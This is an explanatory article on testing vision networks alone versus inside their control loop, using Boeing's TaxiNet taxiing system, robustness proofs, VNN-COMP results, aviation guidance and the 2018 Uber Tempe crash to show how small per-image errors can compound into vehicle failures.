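# Closed-loop and open-loop analysis of vision-based autonomous systems

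## What does it mean to test a vision network alone or inside its control loop?

Some cars, drones and experimental aircraft steer by camera. A neural network called a perception network turns each image into an estimate that the controller uses to steer, such as the vehicle's distance from the centre line or whether an obstacle is present. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune on example images until the outputs mostly match the right answers.

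Engineers can test a vision network alone by running it on labelled images and measuring its errors. They can also test it inside its control loop by connecting it to the controller and a real or simulated vehicle, running the whole system, and checking where the vehicle ends up. A network that passes the first test can still cause the vehicle to drive off the road in the second.

### One turn of the loop

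Boeing is behind an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, and it makes a convenient example because it has few parts. The state of the aircraft, written $x$, is where it really is and how it moves. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, boil this state down to two numbers: the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres between the aircraft and the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and that line. At each time step $t$, four things happen in order:

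$$y_t = c(x_t, e_t) \qquad \text{(camera)}$$
$$z_t = p(y_t) \qquad \text{(perception network)}$$
$$u_t = g(z_t) \qquad \text{(controller)}$$
$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) \qquad \text{(dynamics)}$$

The camera $c$ produces an image $y$, which depends on the aircraft's state and on $e$, everything else that affects the picture, such as sunlight, rain, and dirt on the lens. The network $p$ turns the image into a state estimate $z$, and the controller $g$ computes a steering command $u$ from that estimate. The dynamics $f$, the physics of the aircraft's motion, determine the new state from the old state and the command. The camera then takes its next picture from the new state.

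In the second step, the network has to recover two numbers from an image. Images in Boeing's system have 360 by 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers. The same position can also produce many different images, because light and weather change. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore model the camera as probabilistic, with a range of possible images for each state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) drops $e$ and lets each state produce exactly one image, which simplifies the mathematics but makes the camera model less realistic.

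Inside the control loop, an error in the network's output changes the next image it receives. Suppose the aircraft is 1.0 m to the right of the line, and at each step the controller moves it towards the line by half the offset the network reports. If the network correctly reports 1.0 m, the aircraft moves 0.5 m and ends up 0.5 m from the line. If the network reports 0.6 m, the aircraft moves only 0.3 m, and the camera takes its next picture from 0.7 m away instead of 0.5 m.

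### Open-loop and closed-loop analysis

Open-loop analysis checks a network on fixed inputs that its own outputs do not affect. The tester collects images $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with known true states, computes $z_i = p(y_i)$ for each image, and compares $z_i$ with the true state. The controller and the dynamics are not involved. Closed-loop analysis checks the sensor, network, controller and vehicle together, so all four equations apply and each output $z_t$ affects the next input $y_{t+1}$.

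Both open-loop and closed-loop analysis can use real or synthetic images. Running the network on images saved from a simulator is open-loop analysis with synthetic images, while a test drive on a real road is closed-loop analysis with real ones. Testing on recorded road footage is open-loop, even though a control loop existed during the recording, because a human driver closed that loop and the network under test did not affect where the car went.

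Software engineers call open-loop testing "offline testing" and closed-loop testing "online testing" ("online" here has nothing to do with the internet). Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) use these terms in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They write that developers usually test offline right after training, to see whether the network is accurate on new data, and test online once the network is part of an application such as a driving system.

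Control engineers have long used "open-loop" to describe a kind of controller. A timer that runs a boiler for an hour whatever the temperature of the house is an open-loop controller, while a thermostat, which measures the temperature and responds to it, is a closed-loop one. This usage and the one for testing networks come from the same idea. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, defines a system as closed loop if its parts connect in a cycle and as open loop when something breaks that cycle. The timer-driven boiler never had a cycle, but the taxiing aircraft has one every time it moves. An open-loop analysis of the aircraft's network breaks the cycle only for the test, so "open-loop" describes the test, and the aircraft is still a closed-loop system.

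### Scores for a network, requirements for a vehicle

When a network puts out a number, such as cross-track error, the commonest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of its misses:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i - x_i|$$

If four images have true offsets of 0, 1, 2 and −1 m and the estimates are 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and −1.1 m, the absolute errors are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 m, and the MAE is 0.25 m. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error. It gives the 0.6 m error more weight and is about 0.32 m here. Neither score reflects the direction of the errors or the order in which they occurred.

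When a network sorts images into classes, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of images for which it reports the right class. A confusion matrix holds more. It is a table that counts how often the network reported each true class as each class. In this invented one, a network has to say whether an aircraft is left of the centre line, on it, or right of it:

| True position | Reported left | Reported centre | Reported right | Total |
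|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Centre | 5 | 190 | 5 | 200 |
| Right | 4 | 16 | 30 | 50 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 40 + 190 + 30 = 260 of 300 images, an accuracy of 87%. The network classified 95% of the centred images correctly, but only 60% of the images from the right-hand side. For four of those 50 images it reported "left", the worst possible answer, because a controller acting on it would steer the aircraft further to the right. The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of images. With equal numbers from each position and the same error rates, the network would have scored about 78%.

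Dividing each count by its row total estimates the probability of each output given the aircraft's true position. When the aircraft is on the right-hand side, for instance, the network outputs "centre" with probability 16/50, or 0.32. Păsăreanu and colleagues use this step to build a model of the whole loop from open-loop data.

All these scores compare $z$ with the truth, but a passenger cares about $x$. A system-level property is a requirement on the vehicle's behaviour, such as "never leaves the taxiway". For the Boeing system, an industrial partner set limits of 8 m from the centre line and 35 degrees of heading error, so the first requirement is that the cross-track error stays within 8 m at every time step. An analysis can also give the probability that the aircraft ever crosses the limit, instead of a yes or no. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification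 of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, also look for the starting conditions from which this probability stays below a bound that the user sets.

Such properties depend on more than the network, and often on more than the vehicle. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a test vehicle that must not collide with pedestrians. Whether it collides depends partly on what the pedestrians do. They formally define the property over a whole sequence of states over time. A list of images and estimates contains no such sequence, so checking the property also requires the controller and the dynamics.

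Ul Haq and colleagues score the same driving network offline and online. Offline, they compute its mean absolute error (MAE), which is an average over images. Online, they let the network steer a simulated car and record the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane during the run, so a single large deviation can determine the score. They count a distance of 1.5 m or more as a departure from the lane.

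### Testing and verification

Testing checks a system on some cases, while verification covers all cases within a mathematical model of the system. In his lecture slides *Introduction to Model Checking*, Katoen (2013) repeats an old rule of software engineering that testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none. Model checking is a form of verification in which a program checks whether a property holds in every state that a finite model can reach.

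One of Katoen's examples shows the difference between testing and model checking. Three small programs share a counter. The first adds 1 whenever the counter is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever it is above 0, and the third resets it to 0 whenever it equals 200. The counter can reach −1, even though these checks seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens when the second program checks the counter at 200, pauses while the third resets it to 0, and then subtracts 1. A model checker finds this error because it tries every order, while a test finds it only if the programs happen to run in that order.

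The proof depends on the model, which Katoen lists among the method's drawbacks. It doesn't cover anything the real system does that the model leaves out. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification also often scales poorly because it has to consider every possible execution, and that for large, complex systems the only feasible option is often to sample runs and look for failures. Runs without failures add some confidence but don't amount to a proof, however many there are.

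Cameras make verification even harder. Proving something about every run of the loop requires a mathematical description of each of its four parts, and nobody can write down a formula for the camera, $c$. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the verification literature has mostly dealt with controllers that receive the exact state, which avoids this problem. That paper and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* both replace the camera with a learned image generator, so they verify a loop that contains the generator instead of the camera.

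Both testing and verification can be open-loop or closed-loop. Running a network on a thousand stored images is open-loop testing. Open-loop verification might prove local robustness, which means that the network's output stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given photograph. Simulating a thousand taxi runs is closed-loop testing. Closed-loop verification would prove that no run of the model from any permitted starting position leaves the taxiway.

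### Modular and end-to-end systems

The four equations describe a modular system, in which the network estimates the state and a separate controller computes a command from that estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) restricts its method to systems with these two stages. In an end-to-end system, the network does both jobs. In the simplest version, it maps the image directly to a steering command, $u_t = k(y_t)$, so there is no $z$ to inspect.

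The loop works the same way in both designs, but the open-loop test judges the network's output against a different kind of reference. An aircraft's distance from a painted line can be measured, while a steering command is usually compared with what a human driver did. Ul Haq and colleagues test three end-to-end networks on a public dataset that pairs each road image with the driver's steering angle at that moment. An "error" in their test is therefore a difference from one person's driving, and a slightly different angle may have been just as safe.

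The meaning of "end-to-end" has also broadened. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from camera-to-steering networks such as PilotNet (2016) to current systems that keep much internal structure, including a view of the scene from above, a list of nearby vehicles and a map of the lanes. These still count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together towards the final driving behaviour. Most now output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle, and a controller follows the path. That brings $g$ back into the loop, and Guan and colleagues warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses in the network's plans.

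### From single images to real roads

In practice, tests lie along a scale, and the useful thing to ask of each is where the next image comes from.

| Test | Source of the next image | What the test leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | A fixed collection, in any order | Everything about the vehicle's motion |
| Replayed video | The next recorded frame | Whether the system recovers from its own errors |
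| Short simulated continuation | None: a simulated vehicle follows the plan for a short time | How the network copes in the place where its plan led |
| Full simulation | The simulator draws it from the vehicle's new position | Whether the real world behaves like the simulator |
| Real driving | The real camera at the vehicle's new position | How the system handles events too rare to meet on a test drive |

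Testing on replayed video differs from testing on single images mainly for networks with a memory. Chauffeur, one of the three networks that Ul Haq and colleagues test, computes each steering angle from the previous 100 images, so it needs them in order. Replaying video is still an open-loop test because the network's output doesn't affect the next frame.

Short simulated continuations are harder to classify as open-loop or closed-loop. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark of this kind, starts from real recordings and scores a planned path for safety, progress and comfort, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The network's output moves a simulated vehicle, but in the basic form of the test the network receives no new images, so the test is open-loop by the definition above. Guan and colleagues likewise treat such scores as a proxy for closed-loop driving.

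A full simulation closes the loop. At each step the simulator draws an image, the network produces an output, and the simulator moves the car before drawing the next image. This is slow. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate a little over 700 scenarios, or roughly half an hour each. Testing on real roads removes the doubt about the simulator, but nobody can repeat a real drive exactly with a different network, which makes fair comparison difficult, and a failure can hurt someone. Most closed-loop tests therefore take place in simulators.

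## What do accuracy scores and robustness proofs establish about a vision network?

Developers usually know a vision network's accuracy on stored images before anyone connects it to a simulator. Some also have proofs that small changes to certain images leave its output unchanged. Both kinds of evidence are open-loop. Each supports a precise claim about the network, but a safety case for the vehicle also needs several other claims.

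### What a test score estimates

Suppose a network is right on a share $q$ of all the images that some source could produce. Nobody can check them all, so a tester draws $n$ images, counts $k$ correct outputs, and uses $\hat q = k/n$ as an estimate. If the draws are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for $q$ is

$$\hat q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}$$

If the tester repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true $q$.

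Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet, the perception network in Boeing's taxiing system, on 11,108 images and sorted the heading errors into three ranges. Their counts give these estimates, with intervals from the formula above:

| True heading error | Images | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −35° to −11.67° | 2,101 | 2,010 | 95.7% | 94.8% to 96.5% |
| −11.67° to 11.66° | 7,035 | 4,748 | 67.5% | 66.4% to 68.6% |
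| 11.66° to 35° | 1,972 | 1,017 | 51.6% | 49.4% to 53.8% |
| All | 11,108 | 7,775 | 70.0% | 69.1% to 70.8% |

The overall accuracy figure is precise to within one percentage point, but it applies to the mix of images in this collection, where 63% show an aircraft pointing roughly along the taxiway. The network is right about half the time on images taken when the aircraft has turned more than 11.66° in the positive direction.

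Measuring the rate of rare errors takes far more images. TaxiNet never output a strongly positive heading for any of the 2,101 images with a strongly negative one. When $n$ independent draws contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 0.14% here. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that rate would mean one such error every 70 seconds on average while the aircraft is in that range of headings. To show that an error occurs less than once in a million images, a tester would need about three million images without that error.

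All these figures depend on the images being sampled independently, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If every 100 images in a collection of 11,108 carried only as much information as one independent image, the effective sample would be about 111, and the interval around 70% would widen to 61% to 79%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the assumption that their images are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same in operation, and they leave relaxing it to future research.

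### Local robustness

A test score covers only the images in the sample, plus a statistical inference to others like them. Local robustness is a claim about every image in a precisely defined set. Let $s_j(y)$ be the network's score for class $j$ on image $y$, and let $y_0$ be a chosen image whose right class is $k$. The network is locally robust at $y_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$s_k(y) > s_j(y) \quad \text{for all } j \neq k \text{ and all } y \text{ with } \max_i |y_i - y_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon$$

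This means the right class keeps the highest score however the pixel values change, as long as none changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a network that outputs a number $p(y)$, such as cross-track error, the corresponding property is $|p(y) - p(y_0)| \le \delta$ for every image $y$ in the same set.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common radius is 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A TaxiNet image consists of 216,000 numbers, and each could go down one step, stay the same, or go up one step. That makes up to $3^{216{,}000}$ possible images, a number with more than 100,000 digits, so no test could check them all.

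A network that outputs "0 m" for every picture perfectly satisfies the version of robustness for numerical outputs, with $\delta = 0$, but is useless for steering. Robustness therefore means little unless the network is also accurate at the chosen images.

### A proof on two pixels

The leading proof method, bound propagation, pushes a whole set of images through the network at once and keeps track of the lowest and highest values that each part can take. A network small enough to check by hand shows how. It uses the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, which passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero: $\text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$. The network reads two pixels, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

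$$a_1 = y_1 - y_2, \qquad a_2 = y_1 + y_2 - 1$$
$$m = \text{ReLU}(a_1) - \text{ReLU}(a_2) + 0.05$$

The output $m$ is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, so the network is right whenever $m > 0$. For the image $y_0 = (0.6,\ 0.4)$, $a_1$ is 0.2, $a_2$ is 0, and $m$ is 0.25. With a radius of 0.1, $y_1$ can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and $y_2$ from 0.3 to 0.5. The network is robust at this radius if $m$ stays positive for all these images.

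The crudest method tracks only the range of each value. Over this set, $a_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and $a_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 0.2. The worst combination gives $m \ge 0 - 0.2 + 0.05 = -0.15$, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. That combination can't occur, because the first ReLU outputs 0 only at $y_1 = 0.5$ and the second outputs 0.2 only at $y_1 = 0.7$.

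A better attempt keeps the formulas in $y_1$ and $y_2$ for as long as possible. Since $a_1$ is never negative here, its ReLU changes nothing. The second ReLU has a kink in its range, so the method replaces it with a straight line that lies on or above it, $0.5\,a_2 + 0.1$. Substituting gives

$$m \ge 0.5\,y_1 - 1.5\,y_2 + 0.45 \ge -0.05$$

This is closer, but still no proof. The last step is to split the problem at the kink:

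- If $a_2 \le 0$, the second ReLU outputs 0, and $m = y_1 - y_2 + 0.05 \ge 0.05$.
- If $a_2 \ge 0$, it outputs $a_2$, and $m = (y_1 - y_2) - (y_1 + y_2 - 1) + 0.05 = 1.05 - 2y_2 \ge 0.05$.

Every image in the set falls under one of these cases, so $m$ is always at least 0.05 and the network is robust at this image with radius 0.1. The claim is false at a radius of 0.15 because the image $(0.75,\ 0.55)$ gives $m = 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.05 = -0.05$. Such an image is called a counterexample.

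Splitting into cases and bounding each one is called branch and bound. Its weakness is that thirty ReLUs whose input ranges include the kink can produce over a billion cases, and large networks have many thousands of ReLUs. Verification tools are therefore designed to compute bounds tight enough to settle most cases without further splitting.

### What the tools can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests how well tools can verify neural networks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, up from 16 the year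 before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

A success rate of 94% flatters the state of vision, though. Almost a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 adjustable numbers (parameters) and 30 inputs. The winner's results on image networks vary much more:

| Image network | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Open |
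|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two ResNets, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly ±1 weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner handled the largest network, VGG16, without difficulty, but left 77 tasks unsolved at a radius of 1/255 on transformers two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel vary. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear functions than ReLU networks do, and the designers of the transformer tasks had removed the images that a simple method could verify. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but Ladner and colleagues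 warn that these tasks can't expose false proofs well, because the designers also removed the images with known counterexamples.

Networks that are easy to prove robust also tend to be less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and is proven robust on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained for a radius of 2/255 reached 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. The same design trained for a radius of 8/255 reached 57.2% and 35.5%. Each certified figure combines the results of 10,000 separate proof attempts, so, like ordinary accuracy, it is an estimate from a sample and depends on where the images came from.

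A proof also relies on the program that produced it. The competition's list of incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track shows 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months mainly with an AI coding tool, finished second and doesn't appear on that list. The mathematics also assumes exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them, so answers very close to the boundary can depend on the software.

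### The specification problem

A taxiway operator would want a proof about all images of the taxiway taken with the aircraft two metres left of the line. A verification tool needs that set of images as a formula, and no such formula exists. The set includes images with wet or dry concrete, low sun, worn paint or a dirty lens, and whether an image belongs to it depends on how the image was produced. Many proofs instead cover all images whose pixels are within 1/255 of those in a given photograph, mainly because that set is easy to write as a formula.

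The two sets of images have little in common. If the aircraft moves sideways until the edge of a white line crosses one pixel, that pixel's value might jump from 0.2 to 0.9, or about 180 brightness steps. The new image is then far outside a radius of one step. A sticker on the road, one kind of physical attack, can also move the image outside the radius. Most images inside the radius contain faint patterns of noise that no camera would record.

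One group of VNN-COMP tasks, MetaRoom, covers real camera movement. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. The winner proved robustness in 93 of the 100 tasks and refuted it in 6. However, the movements are only around 0.01 mm along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. If each proof covers 0.01 mm either way, covering two metres would take 100,000 proofs, for one direction of movement in one scanned scene.

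Another way around the problem is to generate the images with a second network. In a group of tasks based on aircraft taxiing, the designers joined an image generator to the controller network, so the combined network takes four numbers as input: cross-track position, heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. A position such as "two metres left" is then a simple condition on one input. The winner settled all 60 tasks, proving 59 and disproving one. As in the closed-loop proofs that replace the camera with a generator, the results hold only for images the generator can produce.

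### From a network that passes to a vehicle that is safe

VNN-COMP concentrates on open-loop properties, as Manzanas Lopez (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 AINNCS*, points out in describing a sister competition for closed-loop ones. To get from "the network passed" to "the vehicle is safe", one needs at least four more premises:

1. The test images resemble the images that the camera will take in operation.
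2. Errors are rare in the situations where they matter.
3. The controller tolerates the errors that remain.
4. Errors don't come in long runs.

Careful image collection can support the claim that the images resemble those encountered in operation, at least for the weather, places and positions the collectors thought of. Even a very good result from checking the network alone can't establish the other premises.

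Judging whether errors are rare where they matter requires knowing which errors could be serious. A one-metre error is harmless when the aircraft is half a metre from the centre line but can be serious at 7.5 m, because the limit is 8 m. The table of heading errors usefully gives an error rate for each range, but it doesn't include the width of the taxiway, the speed of the aircraft or how often the aircraft gets into each position.

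How much network error a system can tolerate depends on its controller and vehicle, so a network with a worse test score can be part of a safer system. A simple controller might move the aircraft by half the reported offset at each step. If the network always reads 0.3 m too far to the right, the aircraft settles 0.3 m to the left of the line, well within the limit. A badly tuned controller that moves the aircraft by 2.5 times the offset fails even with a perfect network. Starting 1 m to the right, the aircraft goes to 1.5 m left, then 2.25 m right, and is more than 8 m from the line after six steps.

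An accuracy score doesn't show whether errors occur in runs. Suppose two networks both score 99%. If the first network's errors are independent, the chance that it is wrong on ten given images in a row is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the second network's errors come from low sun that dazzles the camera for several seconds at a time, nearly every error belongs to a run of ten or more. Robustness proofs don't distinguish the two networks either, because each proof concerns the neighbourhood of a single image, not a sequence of images.

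A perception contract is a bound on estimation error that guarantees the system is safe if the network's error stays within it. Such a contract could replace some of these premises with a proof, but the bound must be derived from the controller and the vehicle, so analyzing the network alone still isn't enough.

### Why engineers check the network first anyway

Component checks are still worthwhile because each one takes little time. The time limits for all 3,373 main-track tasks add up to about 132 hours per tool. Ul Haq and colleagues needed half an hour to simulate each scenario, so the same time would be enough for about 260 simulated drives.

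Accuracy tests and robustness checks also find real defects. Each of the competition winner's 1,182 refutations comes with an input on which the network breaks its stated property, and anyone can rerun that input and get the same result, apart from borderline cases of rounding. A simple search is often enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the competition, found 1,007 counterexamples. Testing the network on its own also helps locate a fault. TaxiNet's developers can use its score of 51.6% on strongly positive headings to decide which images to collect next, whereas a simulated aircraft might leave the taxiway because of the network, the controller or the simulator. Păsăreanu and colleagues add that a fast robustness check could also serve as a run-time guard that rejects outputs likely to be wrong.

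These are good reasons to run component checks early and often, and to reject a network that does badly on them, since a failed check gives the developers something to fix even if some counterexamples turn out to be harmless on the road. They are weaker reasons to trust a network that does well, because passing doesn't test the assumptions about the controller or about consecutive errors.

### What safety guidance asks for

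Aviation guidance calls for evidence about both the learned component and the system around it. The *MLEAP Final Report* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a W-shaped development process with objectives for both the AI component and the whole system. In a paper on its general approach, EASA uses "AI assurance" to mean evidence that a system containing AI works safely and dependably under its declared operating conditions. Robustness testing is one item on the accompanying list, along with requirements, validation and in-service monitoring.

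Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment until 12 August 2026. It would extend the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. A separate EASA proposal would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera-based function can't handle a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI elements in road vehicles.

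Developers mostly decide how to meet such objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes to use, and says it is an open question how to achieve EASA's objectives.

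## How can small errors on single images lead to a crash?

When a network is part of the control loop, its small errors can cause a crash in at least four ways. They can take the vehicle to places the test images didn't cover, push it repeatedly in one direction, occur in many consecutive images, or keep the rest of the software from reacting in time.

### Drifting out of the test set

Suppose a vehicle drifts 0.02 m to the right at every step, perhaps because of a crosswind, and its controller moves it back by 0.2 of the estimated offset:

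$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.02 - 0.2\,z_t$$

With perfect perception, $z_t = x_t$, and the vehicle settles where the correction equals the drift, $0.2x = 0.02$, which is 0.1 m to the right of the line. Starting from the line, it gets within 2 mm of that position in 20 steps.

Now suppose engineers record images from this well-controlled vehicle and use them to test a network that outputs 0 m for every image. The true offset in the recordings is 0.1 m, so the network's mean absolute error is also 0.1 m, which looks very small compared with the taxiway's 8 m limit. But when the controller steers using this network's estimates, it never makes a correction. The offset grows by 0.02 m per step and reaches the limit after 400 steps, or 40 seconds at ten images a second. The network's mean error over that drive is about 4 m, forty times its error on the recordings.

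A second network estimates every position 0.1 m too far to the left. It also outputs 0 m for every recorded image, so any score computed from those images would be the same for both networks. But the second network's output still changes when the vehicle moves, and the vehicle settles 0.2 m from the line.

Between these extremes are networks that respond too weakly. If a network reports a share $s$ of the true offset, the vehicle settles at $0.1/s$ metres:

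| Share of the offset reported | Mean error on the recordings | Where the vehicle settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 m | 0.1 m |
| 50% | 0.05 m | 0.2 m |
| 10% | 0.09 m | 1 m |
| 1% | 0.099 m | 10 m, beyond the limit |
| 0% | 0.1 m | Nowhere |

The last three networks have almost the same test score.

Induced distribution shift is a change in a network's input images caused by the network's own earlier outputs, such as steering commands. The first snow of the winter also changes the images, but it would do so for any network on the same road.

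An open-loop test can catch the useless network if it includes the right images. On images with offsets spread evenly across the taxiway, the network's mean error would be 4 m. Covering the aircraft's cross-track error in steps of 0.1 m and its heading in steps of half a degree takes about 22,400 combinations, which is manageable if the weather isn't varied too. A car in traffic can get into unfamiliar positions in far more ways, and the tester has to guess which positions the network's errors will lead to.

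### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Take away the drift and keep the controller. As in the earlier example with 0.3 m, a constant bias shifts the vehicle by its own size, so a network that always reads 0.5 m too far to the right leaves it 0.5 m to the left of the line. A network whose error alternates between +0.5 m and −0.5 m pushes the vehicle left, then right, and so on. The vehicle settles into a small wobble of size $A$, where

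$$A = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{2 - 0.2} \approx 0.06 \text{ m}$$

Both networks have a mean absolute error and a root mean square error of 0.5 m. If a coin toss decides the sign of the error at each step, the vehicle is typically about 0.17 m from the line.

Reporting the average error with its sign would distinguish the constant bias from the alternating errors, which average to zero. It wouldn't help with errors that change sign slowly, because they also average to zero. If the network's estimate is 0.5 m too far right for five steps and then 0.5 m too far left for five, the vehicle swings 0.25 m to either side. With twenty steps each way, it swings 0.49 m, almost as far as under the constant bias.

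This controller smooths out fast errors because it makes small corrections. With larger corrections, the alternating error can become worse than the constant bias. If the controller corrected 1.8 times the reported offset instead of 0.2 times, the constant bias would still shift the vehicle by 0.5 m, but the alternating error would swing it 4.5 m to each side. Whether bias or noise is worse therefore depends on the controller.

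Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) give an example of accumulation in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. In one simulated scenario, a network's steering error was below 1° on every image in the offline test, but when the same network drove, the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. They attribute this to small errors accumulating over time. A car whose heading is wrong by 1° moves 1.7 cm sideways for every metre it travels, and reaches 1.5 m after 86 m, about six seconds at 50 km/h. The example doesn't separate accumulation from induced distribution shift, and both probably contributed, because a car that has moved a metre sideways also sees different images.

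### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car will brake in time if the network detects the obstacle in at least one of ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But if low sun makes the network miss the obstacle in every frame on one approach in ten, and it misses none on the others, the chance is 1 in 10.

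Most real cases fall in between, and a Markov chain can describe them. This is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a miss follows a miss 90% of the time and follows a detection about 1.1% of the time. The overall miss rate is again 10%, and the chance that ten given consecutive frames are all misses is $0.1 \times 0.9^9$, about 1 in 26.

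A common defence is to act on the majority result from several frames. If each frame has a 10% chance of a miss and the misses are independent, a majority vote over five frames fails only 0.9% of the time. The failure rate stays at 10% when a single cause makes all five frames miss together.

The control loop can make runs of missed detections longer. Braking or turning would change the camera's view, but a car that misses an obstacle does neither. Its next image shows nearly the same scene from slightly closer, so whatever hid the obstacle in one frame probably hides it in the next.

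### Changing labels and the Tempe crash

The software between the perception network and the brakes often needs consistent detections over several frames before it acts. To predict where a pedestrian is going, for example, it has to link the pedestrian's positions over time. Suppose a tracker needs the same label in five consecutive frames. If the label changes with probability 0.05 from one frame to the next, it stays the same in 81% of five-frame stretches. If the probability is 0.5, that falls to 6%. The label can change even when the object is visible and its position is measured correctly in every frame.

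On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The car had one lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software combined all three to classify objects. The logged labels came from radar and lidar, so the crash isn't evidence about a camera network. It shows what unstable labels can do to the software that depends on them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

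| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
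| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected her early and tracked her until the crash, but it discarded her tracking history each time it changed her label. It predicted no motion for an object labelled "other", and it usually predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only from her observed movement, and only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

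A frame-by-frame accuracy score would count every label in the table as wrong. A system that labeled her a bicycle throughout would also score zero, even though it would at least have kept a record of her moving sideways. It is impossible to tell from the log whether that record would have outweighed the assumption that bicycles follow their lane.

The lost seconds mattered because the braking needed to stop rises steeply as the distance shrinks. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a steady deceleration of $v^2/2d$ to stop within distance $d$. When radar first detected the woman, the car was about 107 m away at 44 mph, and stopping would have taken 1.8 m/s², which is gentle braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, with 74 m left, it would have taken 2.7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, when the system first detected an emergency, about 22 m remained and stopping would have taken more than 8 m/s², which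 exceeded Uber's 7 m/s² cap on automatic braking.

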